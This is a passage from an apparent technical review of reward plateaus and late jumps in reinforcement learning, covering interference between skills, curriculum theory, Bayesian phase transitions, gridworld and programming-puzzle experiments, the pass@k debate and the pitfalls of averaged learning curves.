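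For the two rooms, the paper proves that supervised training has no plateau, even though the interference is still −1/2. The proof is about log *J*₁ + log *J*₂, which supervised training maximizes. The plain success rate can still pause briefly. If the agent starts with a success rate of one in a million in room 1 and 10% in room 2, the same equations show room 2 rising to nearly 50% and staying there for a few time units until room 1 catches up. With policy gradient, that pause would last well over a million time units.

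*Ray Interference* hypothesizes that interference between skills may cause the plateaus of some Atari-playing agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts might be skills that interfere with each other. The paper adds that many deep reinforcement-learning agents show no plateaus at all.

Language models provide more direct evidence. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a model on a single hard problem. It scored mostly zero until a lucky success and then learned quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon solved that one but took much longer to learn the hard one. An easy problem on a related subject, which the model could initially solve about as often as the unrelated one, slowed learning on the hard problem much less.

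In another experiment, the model was trained on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. The share of these hard problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts kept rising during training. When 256 easier problems were mixed in, this share rose faster at first but then levelled off at a lower value. Ray interference can account for the levelling off. It also predicts that progress on the hard problems eventually resumes, as happened in the two-problem run.

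*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports similar competition. As training raised a language model's average accuracy, the model became less likely to solve some problems, and it could solve fewer problems when given many attempts. This loss tended to be larger when the researchers measured more interference between two checkpoints. Average reward can therefore rise steadily while performance on part of the task gets worse.

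### Easy and hard problems in one training set

In a newer theory, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about mixing easy and hard problems. They argue in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that easy problems can prepare a model for harder ones if the steps in difficulty are small.

The analysis uses a task in which the agent receives a starting state and a list of *L* instructions. The agent has to apply the instructions in order and earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct. It already knows how to carry out any single instruction, but it has to learn which instruction on the list comes next.

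If the agent gets each step right with probability *s*, it completes a chain of *L* steps with probability about *s*^*L*. Raising *s* from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from 59% to 95% on 5-step chains and from 0.9% to 64% on 45-step chains. Steady improvement on each step can therefore produce a late jump in success on long chains.

The training signal has a similar form. A chain of length *L* pushes the agent to improve with a strength proportional to

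*s*^*L*(1 − *s*)

The agent learns almost nothing from long chains while *s* is low, because it rarely completes one, and little from short chains once *s* is close to 1, because it has few mistakes left to correct. Progress stalls if the short chains stop providing a learning signal before the long ones start to. This can happen because *s* is lower on a longer list, where the agent has more instructions to mix up.

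The theory considers a training set with chains of length *L*₁, *RL*₁, *R*²*L*₁ and so on, in equal shares. A length becomes visible when the agent's success rate on it reaches 1%, and the agent has mastered it at 99%. If the ratio *R* is large, the time between mastering one length and visible progress on the next grows in proportion to

*d*^(*C* − 1)

where *d* is the number of possible states and *C* is the shortest chain length. If *R* is a moderate constant of at least 2, this time grows no faster than

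*d*^(*C* − 1 − *C*²/(*C* + *R*))

Both expressions omit logarithmic terms and a common factor that depends on the learning rate and the longest chain. With *C* = 4 and *R* = 2, doubling the number of states makes the large-gap plateau eight times as long but raises the upper limit for the small-gap plateau by only about a quarter.

In both cases the agent goes from visible progress to mastery comparatively quickly. When the gaps are small, each length still has its own jump, but the jumps are so close together that the average over all lengths looks smooth.

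These results hold under strong assumptions. The single-step skill is perfect and training does not change it. The agent initially pays equal attention to every instruction. Applying the instructions in the wrong order almost never leads to the right final state, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent followed the list. (The instructions form a finite non-abelian simple group.) The updates are small and follow the exact gradient, and the formulas describe what happens as *d* grows without limit. For *R* to count as "large", it has to grow along with *d*.

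Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small simulated agent. With chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the agent improved on one length after another, with short plateaus. With chains of 5 and 35 steps, its success rate on the 35-step chains stayed near zero throughout training. The theory predicted this plateau, but also a jump that never came, so it is unclear from this run whether the agent needed more training or would never have learned the longer chains.

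Two language models were then trained to multiply numbers of equal length, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct product. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 training updates when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers. When it was trained on only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers when trained on each length alone.

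In the mixed training, the smaller model practised either on every length from three to nine digits or only on three, six and nine. When every length was included, accuracy rose on one length after another, and the model eventually solved some nine-digit problems. With only three lengths, six-digit accuracy improved after a long delay and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero. Lack of practice does not explain this, because nine-digit problems made up a third of the three-length training set and only a seventh of the other.

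The comparison is less clean for the larger model, which was trained on lengths of 4, 6 and 10 digits in one case and 4, 10 and 18 in the other. The second set therefore had both larger gaps and a much harder top level.

The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formulas. Going from three digits to six is a ratio of 2, which is a small gap under the theorem, but the number of steps in a multiplication grows faster than the number of digits. The measurements are also coarse. The researchers tested each length on 200 problems every 25 updates, and a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.5%, which is above the theory's threshold for visible progress.

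In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The training was supervised, but the error still stayed high for a long stretch and then fell suddenly, so the supervised two-room calculation does not apply to every network.

For each output, the researchers measured how much of the network's attention went to the numbers it needed. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 and was already rising when the error had barely begun to fall. During the plateau, the network also gave the right first output, which only required copying a number.

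Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, while reducing that attention to a half or a fifth lengthened the plateau. This is good evidence of hidden progress in these networks, though an agent trained by reward could have a plateau for other reasons.

Difficulty gaps also cannot explain everything that happens in mixed training. In the two-problem experiment, the related and unrelated easy problems were about equally easy, yet one slowed the model down much more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory varies only problem length, while a real problem may be hard because it requires a rare skill or comes from an unfamiliar subject. Within those limits, the theory predicts a late jump like the one *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports for hard programming problems.

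### Switching from a simple policy to a complex one

A third explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting and revises these probabilities, called the posterior, as it sees more episodes, instead of adjusting one set of parameters step by step. A policy's regret and complexity determine how much probability it receives. Regret, *G*, is how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible return. Complexity, λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set for the policy to work.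 When λ is low, a large region of settings does almost equally well.

After *n* episodes, the posterior probability of the region around a policy is roughly proportional to e^(−*F*), with

*F* = *nG* + λ log *n*

The quantity *F* is called the free energy, and the policy with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The cost of regret grows in proportion to *n* and the cost of complexity only with its logarithm. A simple policy with a worse return can therefore lead at first, but a better and more complex one eventually overtakes it. The switch comes at the number of episodes *n*\* for which

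*n*\* / log *n*\* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

For example, suppose the complex policy has a regret 0.1 lower and a complexity 10 higher. The ratio is 100, which gives a switch at about 647 episodes. (The equation has another solution near *n* = 1, but the formula is only valid for large *n*.) The favoured policy changes abruptly even though the evidence accumulates steadily. The simple policy is hundreds of thousands of times as probable as the complex one after 500 episodes, but only about 50 times as probable after 600. The complex policy is about 90 times as probable as the simple one after 700 episodes, and hundreds of thousands of times as probable after 800.

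The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log *n*, including the effect of the learner's starting probabilities. In this example, an omitted constant of 5 would shift the switch by about 60 episodes. Elliott and colleagues point out that different starting probabilities can delay or remove a switch, and they leave experiments to show whether the omission is harmless. Their proof also assumes that an optimal policy receives the optimal return practically every time, which holds in a deterministic environment but fails in games with random slips, such as FrozenLake.

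A more serious limitation is that nearly all agents learn by gradient updates rather than Bayesian ones. A Bayesian learner compares all policies at once and can shift probability from one to another, however far apart their parameters are. A gradient algorithm has to follow a path between them, and may move slowly or get stuck. Also, *n* does not correspond directly to the steps or updates on a reward curve. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of learning an open problem, although they did see regret fall as complexity rose, as predicted, in a small gridworld.

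Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed a link between dynamical and Bayesian phase transitions in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its good solutions look like regular polygons, and moving from a pentagon to a hexagon lowers the error from 0.069 to 0.048 while raising the complexity from 7 to 8.5. Gradient training moved through such solutions in sudden steps, with the error falling as the estimated complexity rose.

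According to the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", each such step in gradient training has a corresponding switch in the Bayesian posterior behind it. The experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it, and the hypothesis doesn't predict when the step will occur in training.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) supply part of the missing connection in *Almost Bayesian*. They argue that late in training, with reasonable settings, stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method for neural networks) settles into something close to a modified Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which parameters it can reach. Their argument describes the state in which training settles locally. Predicting when a late jump will start would require a theory of how long the algorithm takes to leave one such state for another, so *n*\* cannot yet be used for that.

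### Stalled runs and saturated runs

A curve can also be flat because the agent has learned all it will learn. Verma distinguishes these saturated runs from stalled ones, in which the agent could still improve but receives no usable training signal.

The distinction is easiest to see in GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from that group. Verma therefore recommends recording the share of these unanimous groups. In a saturated run, rewards still vary within groups but the average reward is close to its ceiling, as in a run on grade-school mathematics problems that levelled off at 94–95%. In a stalled run, most groups are unanimous. A saturated run should stop, while a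 stalled one needs a different reward or easier problems.

One of Verma's stalled runs had a reward of exactly zero for 156 training updates because the model could not solve any of its problems. Another run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, only looked stalled. About 70% of its updates had zero reward and zero loss. Verma had written the order to stop it before noticing that the remaining updates had a mean reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning steadily from them.

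The share of unanimous groups is hard to interpret on its own. If a model solves every problem with probability 95%, all eight attempts succeed in 66% of groups. This saturated model would count as stalled under the rule that mostly unanimous groups mean a stalled run. Verma also suggests recording unanimous successes and unanimous failures separately, which distinguishes a saturated model from a stalled one.

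Even the separate counts measure only the signal available at the moment. The one-parameter policy at 0.1% success would fail all eight attempts in 99% of groups, even though its success rate would later jump under exact policy gradient. In the middle of the plateau in the two-room example, about 93% of groups would have identical outcomes, all successes in one room and all failures in the other. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so an agent in either position might improve slowly, make no progress until a lucky success, or never improve.

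Flattening near the top of the curve is also ambiguous, because learning may have either stopped or slowed. The one-parameter policy has no ceiling below 100%, but it takes 27 time units to go from 10% to 90% and another 95 to reach 99%. Someone who stopped training at 95% because the curve had levelled off would miss the remaining improvement.

### Several causes for the same shape

Exact policy gradient on one parameter produces a curve that stays near zero for 1,000 units of training and then passes 50% within the next 15. The same shape can come from an agent that needed one lucky success, a long chain that became learnable after the shorter ones, or a Bayesian learner that switched to a more complex policy. The theories show that a plateau and a late jump are compatible with learning, and in some cases with steady learning. They give no reason to assume hidden progress in a particular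 plateau, since an agent that never improves produces the same flat line.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to measure something besides the average reward. For the one-parameter policy, the number of attempts per success should fall steadily throughout the plateau. If the jump comes from a lucky success, that number should stay constant until the success occurs. If interference is the cause, one part of the task should get worse while another improves. Under the chain theory, accuracy on single steps should rise, and under the Bayesian account, complexity should jump when the reward does.

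## Experiments in which the agent's strategy could be checked

In a few experiments, researchers knew what the agent was doing without having to infer it from the reward. One environment was so small that they could read off the agent's choice in every possible situation. In another experiment, the agent wrote programs, which anyone can run and inspect.

### Five policies for finding cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory in a gridworld of 13 by 13 cells, with walls around the edge. A mouse (the agent) moves up, down, left or right through the 121 inner cells to reach a piece of cheese. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ for every extra move. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese on different cells, so the researchers could calculate each checkpoint's expected return exactly. Their curves therefore contain no evaluation noise, and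 any plateau in them is a real pause in improvement.

The cheese appears on a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. At α = 0.68, it is in the corner in about a third of episodes. A mouse can therefore do fairly well by heading for the corner and ignoring the cheese, and many runs passed through policies of that kind:

| Policy | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Moves at random |
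| Phase 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| Phase 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner |
| Phase 2b | Does the same, but passes through the cheese if it lies on a shortest path |
| Phase 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, which is optimal |

In phase 1, the mouse wastes half its moves once it reaches the top or left wall. Phase 2b removes this waste, but the mouse still never reaches cheese below it or to its right. Counting the placements shows that it finds randomly placed cheese 29% of the time, which at α = 0.68 means success in about 52% of all episodes. A reward curve shows this as a plateau at a middling return, which doesn't reveal that the mouse always finds the cheese when it is in the corner and usually fails when it is elsewhere.

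To determine when the transitions happened, the researchers treated each policy as a list of probabilities, four for each of the 14,520 placements, and measured the straight-line distance between these lists. A checkpoint counts as being in a phase if its distance from the nearest policy of that phase is less than 0.15 of the largest possible distance. The time between transitions hardly changed for cutoffs between 0.10 and 0.16. Cutoffs above 0.16 date phase 2b too early, because phase 1 is already that close to it. A cutoff of 0.15 must therefore date phase 2b near the beginning of the transition. With cutoffs below 0.05, no checkpoint in any run counts as being in a phase, so the real policies only approximated the named ones.

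The study covered eight settings, which combined two values of α with four of γ, and about 25 seeds in each. All runs reached phase 1 quickly. For the move from phase 1 to phase 2b, Elliott and colleagues fitted the formula

number of training updates ≈ 176 + 459α + 12/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975 this gives about 970 updates, or 600 million steps, and every run was within about 30% of its prediction. Runs that differed only in their seed therefore made this jump within a factor of two of one another. Luck matters much less here than for agents waiting for a single success, whose waits typically spanned a factor of 58, because each update averages over 9,600 copies of the environment. The settings had a larger effect than the seed. With α at 0.47, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 triples the predicted wait. At α = 0.68 and γ = 0.99, at least some runs skipped phase 2b and went straight to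 the optimal policy, so the same agent can produce a curve with one late jump or two.

The times for reaching phase 3 are less reliable, because every run ended after 5 billion steps and, at α = 0.47 and γ = 0.99, some runs had not reached it by then. The published times exclude those runs and so are too short on average, as Elliott and colleagues point out.

### A difference that reward does not show

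According to the free-energy theory, each transition should also raise the complexity λ, which reflects how precisely the network's weights have to be set. To estimate λ, Elliott and colleagues let the weights of a checkpoint drift at random, with a pull towards low regret and towards their original values, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. In 23 runs at α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975, the estimates averaged 31 in phase 1 (standard deviation 3), 107 in phase 2b (standard deviation 16) and 562 in phase 3 (standard deviation 40). They chose this setting because it gave the largest share of runs with both transitions, so the estimates come from runs that went through all three phases.

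These estimates make the order of the phases clear, but the size of the last estimate is questionable. An estimate of 562 means that the drifting networks lost, on average, 0.56 out of a maximum return below 1. The method assumes that the weights stay near the solution, and Elliott and colleagues warn against letting them drift until the network is no better than a generic policy.

Two findings count against the possibility that complexity is just regret in other units. Across 21 runs, the relation between the two was clearly nonlinear. And in the later parts of phases 2b and 3, the complexity estimate fell slowly while the policy and its regret hardly changed, so the weights were still changing in a way that the reward curve could not show.

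The most informative comparison uses only the states in which the cheese is in the corner. In these states, networks in phases 2b and 3 all take a shortest path to the corner and earn the maximum return, so reward cannot distinguish them. The complexity estimates still averaged 103 in phase 2b and 246 in phase 3. These averages differ by more than four standard errors, but the phase 3 estimates had a standard deviation of 149. If they are roughly normally distributed, about one phase 3 run in six would score below the phase 2b average. The measure therefore shows that the two groups of networks differ, but it could not reliably identify the phase of a single checkpoint.

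Moving the cheese is an easier way to tell the two policies apart in the gridworld. An internal measure would be more useful in a task where nobody knows what to change.

### Puzzles that a model could not solve

*RL Grokking Recipe* introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems for language models. Its main puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for these factories, so the model could not have seen solutions written in it. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept a robot exactly when its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

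Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If all 100 test puzzles were attempted 128 times, for 12,800 failures in total, its average success rate was below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then tried three kinds of training. The first rewarded only programs that passed every test case, and the model made no progress. The second gave partial credit for each test case passed. The reward rose but levelled off after about 100 updates, and fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. The third began with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then jumped to nearly 100%.

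The 450 updates of that plateau start at the switch to all-or-nothing reward, when the model had already learned from a more informative reward. That earlier training made the jump possible, so the jump was not an effect of all-or-nothing reward alone. In the two control runs, which each used only one of the rewards, neither reward was enough by itself.

"Below 1%" also covers success rates that would affect learning very differently. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.5%, nearly four programs per update would be correct, and the model could learn steadily from them. At 0.01%, only one program every 13 updates would be correct on average, and the timing of the jump would depend much more on chance.

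There is little evidence that the jump is repeatable. The published settings list a single seed, and the "4 runs" behind each score are repeated evaluations. The paper reports no repeated training runs, probably because 1,000 updates took about three days on 16 high-end processors. Similar jumps occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and with the smaller model on other problems, so a freak result is unlikely, but these jumps do not show how much the figure of 450 updates would vary or how many runs would never jump. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of sudden transitions in a network with only 12,000 parameters, found that tiny rounding differences decided the outcome for a sixth of its seeds. It recommends treating a dramatic jump in one run as a hypothesis.

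On REGEX, a related family in which the tape must match a more general pattern, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate jumped to a high level, then collapsed as training continued.

Because the answers are programs, readers can check what changed. *RL Grokking Recipe* prints two answers to the blue-red-red-red puzzle, one from before training and one from after. In the first, the model already describes the right method, which is to track how much of the sequence has appeared so far, but its program rejects the robot at the first wrong colour. In the second, the program goes back to an earlier state and keeps looking. In this example, the model learned to correctly implement a method it could already describe. One pair of answers is not enough to tell whether this was typical.

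Tests on unfamiliar problems can also help reveal what strategy a model has learned. In a separate experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygons. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near update 200. On new problems, it reached 70–85% at the training difficulty but only single-digit percentages at the hard level. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost no problems with perfectly periodic paths. A fully general simulator should handle periodic paths too, so the model had probably learned something narrower.

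### The pass@k test

Researchers dispute whether such training creates new abilities. In 2025, most of the debate concerned mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more reliable at problems it could already solve, an effect others call sharpening.

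Their evidence is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k for that problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* include at least one correct one. With 3 correct attempts out of 128, pass@1 is 2.3% and pass@64 is 88%.

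Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained on competition mathematics:

| Training updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
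|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between updates 150 and 450, success rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Over the whole run, pass@256 on the 821 test problems fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

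*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) interprets such results in what is now the usual way. Gains that shrink as *k* grows suggest sharpening, while gains that persist at large *k* mean the model can solve more problems.

### Objections to the test

With enough attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the original model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

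*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different conclusion by having another language model check the reasoning in every correct answer. When both the answer and the reasoning had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME for up to 1,024 attempts. This method can cover far more answers than a manual check, but it depends on the checking model, which may be more likely to approve a trained model's solutions because they are tidier. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, need no checker because they count only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts, a standard that guessing rarely meets.

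Many of the reported crossings, where the original model overtakes the trained one, may also be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) requires statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss on the same problems. Of nine published models tested with their usual answer-length limits, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues had also analysed did not meet the standard. But the test often lacks statistical power. In one comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, it had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

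The limit on answer length matters because an answer that exceeds it counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one original model exceeded the limit in 31% of its answers and its trained version in 12%. Their curves did not cross at that limit, but they crossed when the same problems were run with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems with the longer limit. Both models with 1.5 billion parameters had real crossings, and one of them gained 7.6 points at a single attempt but lost 2.0 points at 128 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss for either model with 7 billion parameters. So some training reduces what a model can solve in many attempts, but this is not a general rule.

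Yang's counts for individual problems show how the losses arise. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. The trained model did better on most hard problems, and the loss at large *k* came from the 2–3% of problems on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the losses to training that makes the model commit to one approach and abandon rarer correct ones.

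A falling total can therefore hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

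Verma calls the case for sharpening "decisive" after an experiment in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures are consistent with solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, which would make the drop a single problem.

Claims of new abilities can rest on equally small numbers. *KARL* (2026), which trained models to search for information, counts problems as newly solved if the original model had failed them in 16 attempts. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 44% chance of failing all 16. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, allowed 64 attempts. On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first, the trained model solved five that the original had not and failed one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable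 would occur 11% of the time. A second set of 100 search questions gave the same result, and the probability for the combined ten gains and two losses is about 2%. This is moderate evidence from one trained model.

### What counts as a new ability

DELTA does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, because it changed the reward. With the all-or-nothing reward alone, its model learned nothing on HAS. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with a simpler task, in which a model had to produce a particular film quotation. The model failed when only the exact text was rewarded, but learned the quotation when the reward depended on how many characters were still wrong. The second reward, however, is calculated from the answer and gradually reveals it. DELTA's partial credit reveals less, since it reports only how many test cases a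 program passes.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason to expect sharpening. Much training penalizes a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and a strong penalty mainly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because neither the DELTA runs nor the run in the table above used one. The training objective also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a different objective raised pass@k above the original model's in most of its tests, even at very large *k*.

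The same paper notes the more basic difficulty that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it would solve everything with unlimited attempts. "Could already solve" therefore only has meaning for a stated number of attempts.

A phase 3 mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese from every starting position, which a mouse moving at random has practically no chance of doing. Pass@k can hide this difference. If the cheese lies five cells up and five to the left, 252 shortest paths lead to it, and a mouse moving at random follows one of them in about one attempt out of 4,200. In 4,096 attempts, the most that Yang gave any model, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Judged by pass@k, then, the untrained mouse could often find a shortest path already, and training only made it reliable.

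Much of the dispute is therefore about whether having an ability means solving a problem once or solving a whole family of problems reliably. DELTA's model gained an ability by the second standard, since it went from almost no correct programs to nearly 100% on puzzles it had not trained on. It is less certain that the model gained one by the first standard, because nobody knows whether the original model would have solved some of those puzzles in 100,000 attempts.

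### From small tasks to larger ones

The gridworld experiment, though small, shows that agents can earn equal reward with different strategies and that a network can keep changing during a reward plateau. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule, so these results hold however common such cases are elsewhere.

Rates and times are harder to generalize to other settings. The mouse's wait of 970 updates depends on γ, α and the 614,400 steps in each update. The gridworld also has no random slips and few enough states to list. The researchers looked at many runs before naming its policies, and their rule can recognize only the policies they named. Nobody can list all of a language model's possible policies or check every possible input, so a claim about its strategy has to rest on a sample of tests.

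Closely related tasks can give different results. The warm-up that worked on HAS failed on PREPEND, another Manufactoria family, where the program must add colours to the front of the tape. The success rate on PREPEND stayed at zero. Practice on REGEX prepared the model for HAS, but practice on an about equally hard family, which involved comparing binary numbers, did not.

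## Repeated runs and averaged curves

A jump in a single run could be due to its random seed. Repeating the run with new seeds shows whether the jump recurs, how much its timing varies and how many runs never show it. But researchers usually average the repeated runs into one curve, which can have a shape that none of the individual runs had. Psychologists encountered this problem long before reinforcement learning existed, because people and animals also learn at different speeds.

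### The telegraphers' plateau

In studies published in 1897 and 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter measured how people learned to take down Morse code, and found that progress seemed to stop for a while and then resume. Watson (2002), in *Re: AUDITORY Digest*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, says this work led to the explanation that operators wrote down one letter at a time until they could get no faster that way, and then learned to listen for larger patterns. People who attribute a late jump in reward to a new strategy make much the same inference. Watson adds that, statistically, the telegraphers' plateaus seem to be "more in the eye of the beholder".

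According to *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a psychology journal article, experimental psychologists were already debating whether plateaus were real when their field was new. Fred Keller titled his 1958 paper on the subject "The Phantom Plateau". A textbook chapter on cognition, *Chapter 07* (2011), calls the temporary plateau a myth, citing the gradual improvement that Fitts and Posner reported in 1967. Lesgold, who had seen people get worse as well as better at medical diagnosis with practice, found the earlier discussions superficial because they simply blamed plateaus on poorly designed training.

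The dispute is hard to settle partly because the shape of a learning curve depends on how the researcher scores performance. Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs warned in 1957 that an arbitrary cutoff can determine it. For example, suppose a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving line, and the score is the share of time that the pointer stays within a certain distance of it. The errors follow a bell curve, and their standard deviation halves with every ten hours of practice:

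| Practice | Standard deviation of the error | Time within 0.5 cm | Time within 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4 cm | 10% | 68% |
| 10 hours | 2 cm | 20% | 95% |
| 20 hours | 1 cm | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.5 cm | 68% | over 99.9% |

The same learner appears to improve faster and faster with the strict cutoff, but to have almost finished improving after ten hours with the lenient one. An all-or-nothing reward is also a cutoff, and a strict one can hide a lot of early progress.

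### Ten learners and their average

In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned of a problem with averaging curves that arises however carefully researchers choose the score. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) summarises his warning that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average, so the average generally cannot reveal the form of any of them.

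For example, suppose ten agents are trained in the room with the key and the door. Each agent opens the door in 10% of its episodes at first, then jumps to 60% and stays there. One agent jumps after 1 million steps, another after 2 million, and so on up to 10 million.

| Steps | Agents that have jumped | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0 | 10% |
| 3.5 million | 3 | 25% |
| 5.5 million | 5 | 35% |
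| 8.5 million | 8 | 50% |
| 10.5 million | 10 | 60% |

The mean climbs by 5 points every million steps, and after a little smoothing it looks like a straight line. At 5.5 million steps the mean is 35%, but no agent ever had that success rate. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that the agents learned gradually over 10 million steps and were about halfway there at 5.5 million.

If *F*(*t*) is the share of agents that have jumped by step *t*, the mean success rate is

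10% + 50% × *F*(*t*)

The mean curve shows the distribution of onset times. It is steep where many agents' performance jumps at about the same step, and its slope does not show how long each agent took to improve.

An averaged curve can lack an initial plateau and a jump even when every run has both. This happens when each agent is waiting for one lucky success, with the same small chance in every episode. *F*(*t*) is then close to 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the mean wait, and the curve rises fastest at the start before levelling off. With a mean wait of a million episodes, 39% of agents have jumped after half a million, 63% after one million and 86% after two million.

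Averaging can also produce a plateau that no individual agent had. If five of the ten agents jump at 1 million steps and the other five at 9 million, the mean stays at 35% for the 8 million steps in between. The mean also stays flat if one agent's performance collapses while another's improves by the same amount.

Even when all the individual curves are smooth, their average can follow a different formula. Suppose each learner's error shrinks as e^(−*rt*), and the rate *r* varies between learners according to an exponential distribution with mean *r̄*. The average error is then

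1 / (1 + *r̄t*)

which is a power law. When *r̄t* reaches 9, the average error is still a tenth of its starting value, while a learner with exactly the average rate has an error of about a hundredth of a percent. The slow learners dominate the tail. Psychologists long regarded a power law as the normal course of human practice, and several have argued that it comes from averaging.

### Individual people and animals

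According to *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015), Gallistel and colleagues examined animals individually in 2004, using running totals of each animal's learned responses from several experiments. The slopes of these totals changed abruptly. Running totals are suited to showing such changes because they need no averaging window.

Donner and Hardy wanted to know whether people's curves also have breaks. They took 25,280 curves from an online brain-training program. Each curve contained one person's first 500 scores on one of four tasks, such as judging whether a symbol matches the previous one. A single power law fitted the average curve for each task almost perfectly, but a chain of two or three power laws usually fitted individual curves better.

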